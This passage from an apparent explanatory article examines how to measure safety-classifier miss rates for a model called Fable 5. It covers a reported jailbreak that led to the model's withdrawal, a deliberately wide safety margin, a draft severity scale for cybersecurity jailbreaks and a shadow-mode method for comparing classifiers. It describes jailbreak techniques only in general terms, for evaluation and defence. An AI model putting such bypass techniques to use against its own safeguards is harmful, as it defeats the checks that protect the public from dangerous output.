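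The bug bounty result and the Amazon finding are consistent, because the bounty result was about universal jailbreaks and Amazon's technique was narrow, according to Anthropic. But 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak gave the company very little evidence about how soon somebody would report a narrow one, and a narrow one was enough to take the model off the market. Even for universal jailbreaks, zero in 1,000 hours is compatible with a rate of one every 330 hours.

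Anthropic's posts about the launch and the redeployment give no estimate of the miss rate on live traffic, so the episode can't show that its pre-launch estimates were wrong. A single reported bypass isn't enough to estimate the rate, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many attempts failed or how many other people succeeded. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so even a careful audit would have covered very little traffic.

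### The safety margin

Anthropic trained a new classifier before the redeployment and reported that it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That implies a miss rate under 1% for one known technique that the classifier was trained to stop, but it doesn't predict the miss rate for the next technique. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive.

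Many of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, called a safety margin, and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This is like choosing the threshold of 0.20 over 0.50 for the twenty scored outputs in the first section, accepting more false alarms in order to miss less harmful content.

The margin is also supposed to help against jailbreaks. A technique that makes a request look only slightly safer than it is may get a harmless request from the margin past the classifier, but not a dangerous one. Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be of this minor kind. The margin offers much less protection against a technique that makes a dangerous request look completely ordinary.

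When a classifier's rules also block a margin of harmless requests, evaluators need to state what counts as a miss. Suppose that in one month the classifier should block 10,000 requests under its rules, of which 1,000 are harmful and 9,000 are harmless requests in the margin. It lets through two of the harmful requests and 98 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate is 1% if a miss is any request the rules should have blocked, and 0.2% if only harmful requests count. Anthropic and the government could therefore agree on every verdict the classifier gave and still disagree about whether it had failed.

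### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Anthropic responded to that kind of disagreement with a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Anthropic adds up scores for four properties of a technique:

1. Capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
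2. Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on.
3. Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow technique has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the technique is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. In examples from *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, and a simple attack found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

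The scale is a step towards premise 4, that the loss should match the harm. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. If the factor were five, one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 125 at CJS-1, so a count of jailbreaks would be almost meaningless. The scale still doesn't give an expected loss, because it grades techniques rather than outputs, and the developer would also need to know how often people use each technique.

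The loss can also change while the classifier and its traffic stay the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have given attackers a new capability. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would give them no new capability.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's technique would probably be CJS-0 or close to it on Anthropic's account, because weaker models produced the same results. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The grade would be more convincing if someone other than the model's developer assigned it and tested what the technique could obtain beyond the original report.

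### Comparing an old classifier with a new one

Fable 5's biology classifier changed in the opposite direction. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people could use it sooner for other purposes. On 7 August, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier with more detailed rules about what is harmless. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. Questions about lab results and symptoms should now mostly get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked.

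An 85% reduction in blocks doesn't show how many of the newly allowed requests are harmful. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no miss rate. Results from any tests of the old biology classifier may not hold for the new one, because it allows requests that the old one would have blocked.

A developer in this position can measure the change in misses with much less reviewing than she would need to measure the miss rate itself. She runs the new classifier in shadow mode, as Anthropic did with Constitutional Classifiers++, while the old one continues to do the blocking. Where the two agree, switching makes no difference to the number of misses, so reviewers need to read only the cases where they disagree. If the old classifier blocks 1,000 items in a month and the new one blocks 150 of the same items and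 nothing else, 850 reviews are enough to count every additional miss on that month's traffic. The count excludes misses that both classifiers share and anything people try only after noticing that the new classifier is more permissive.
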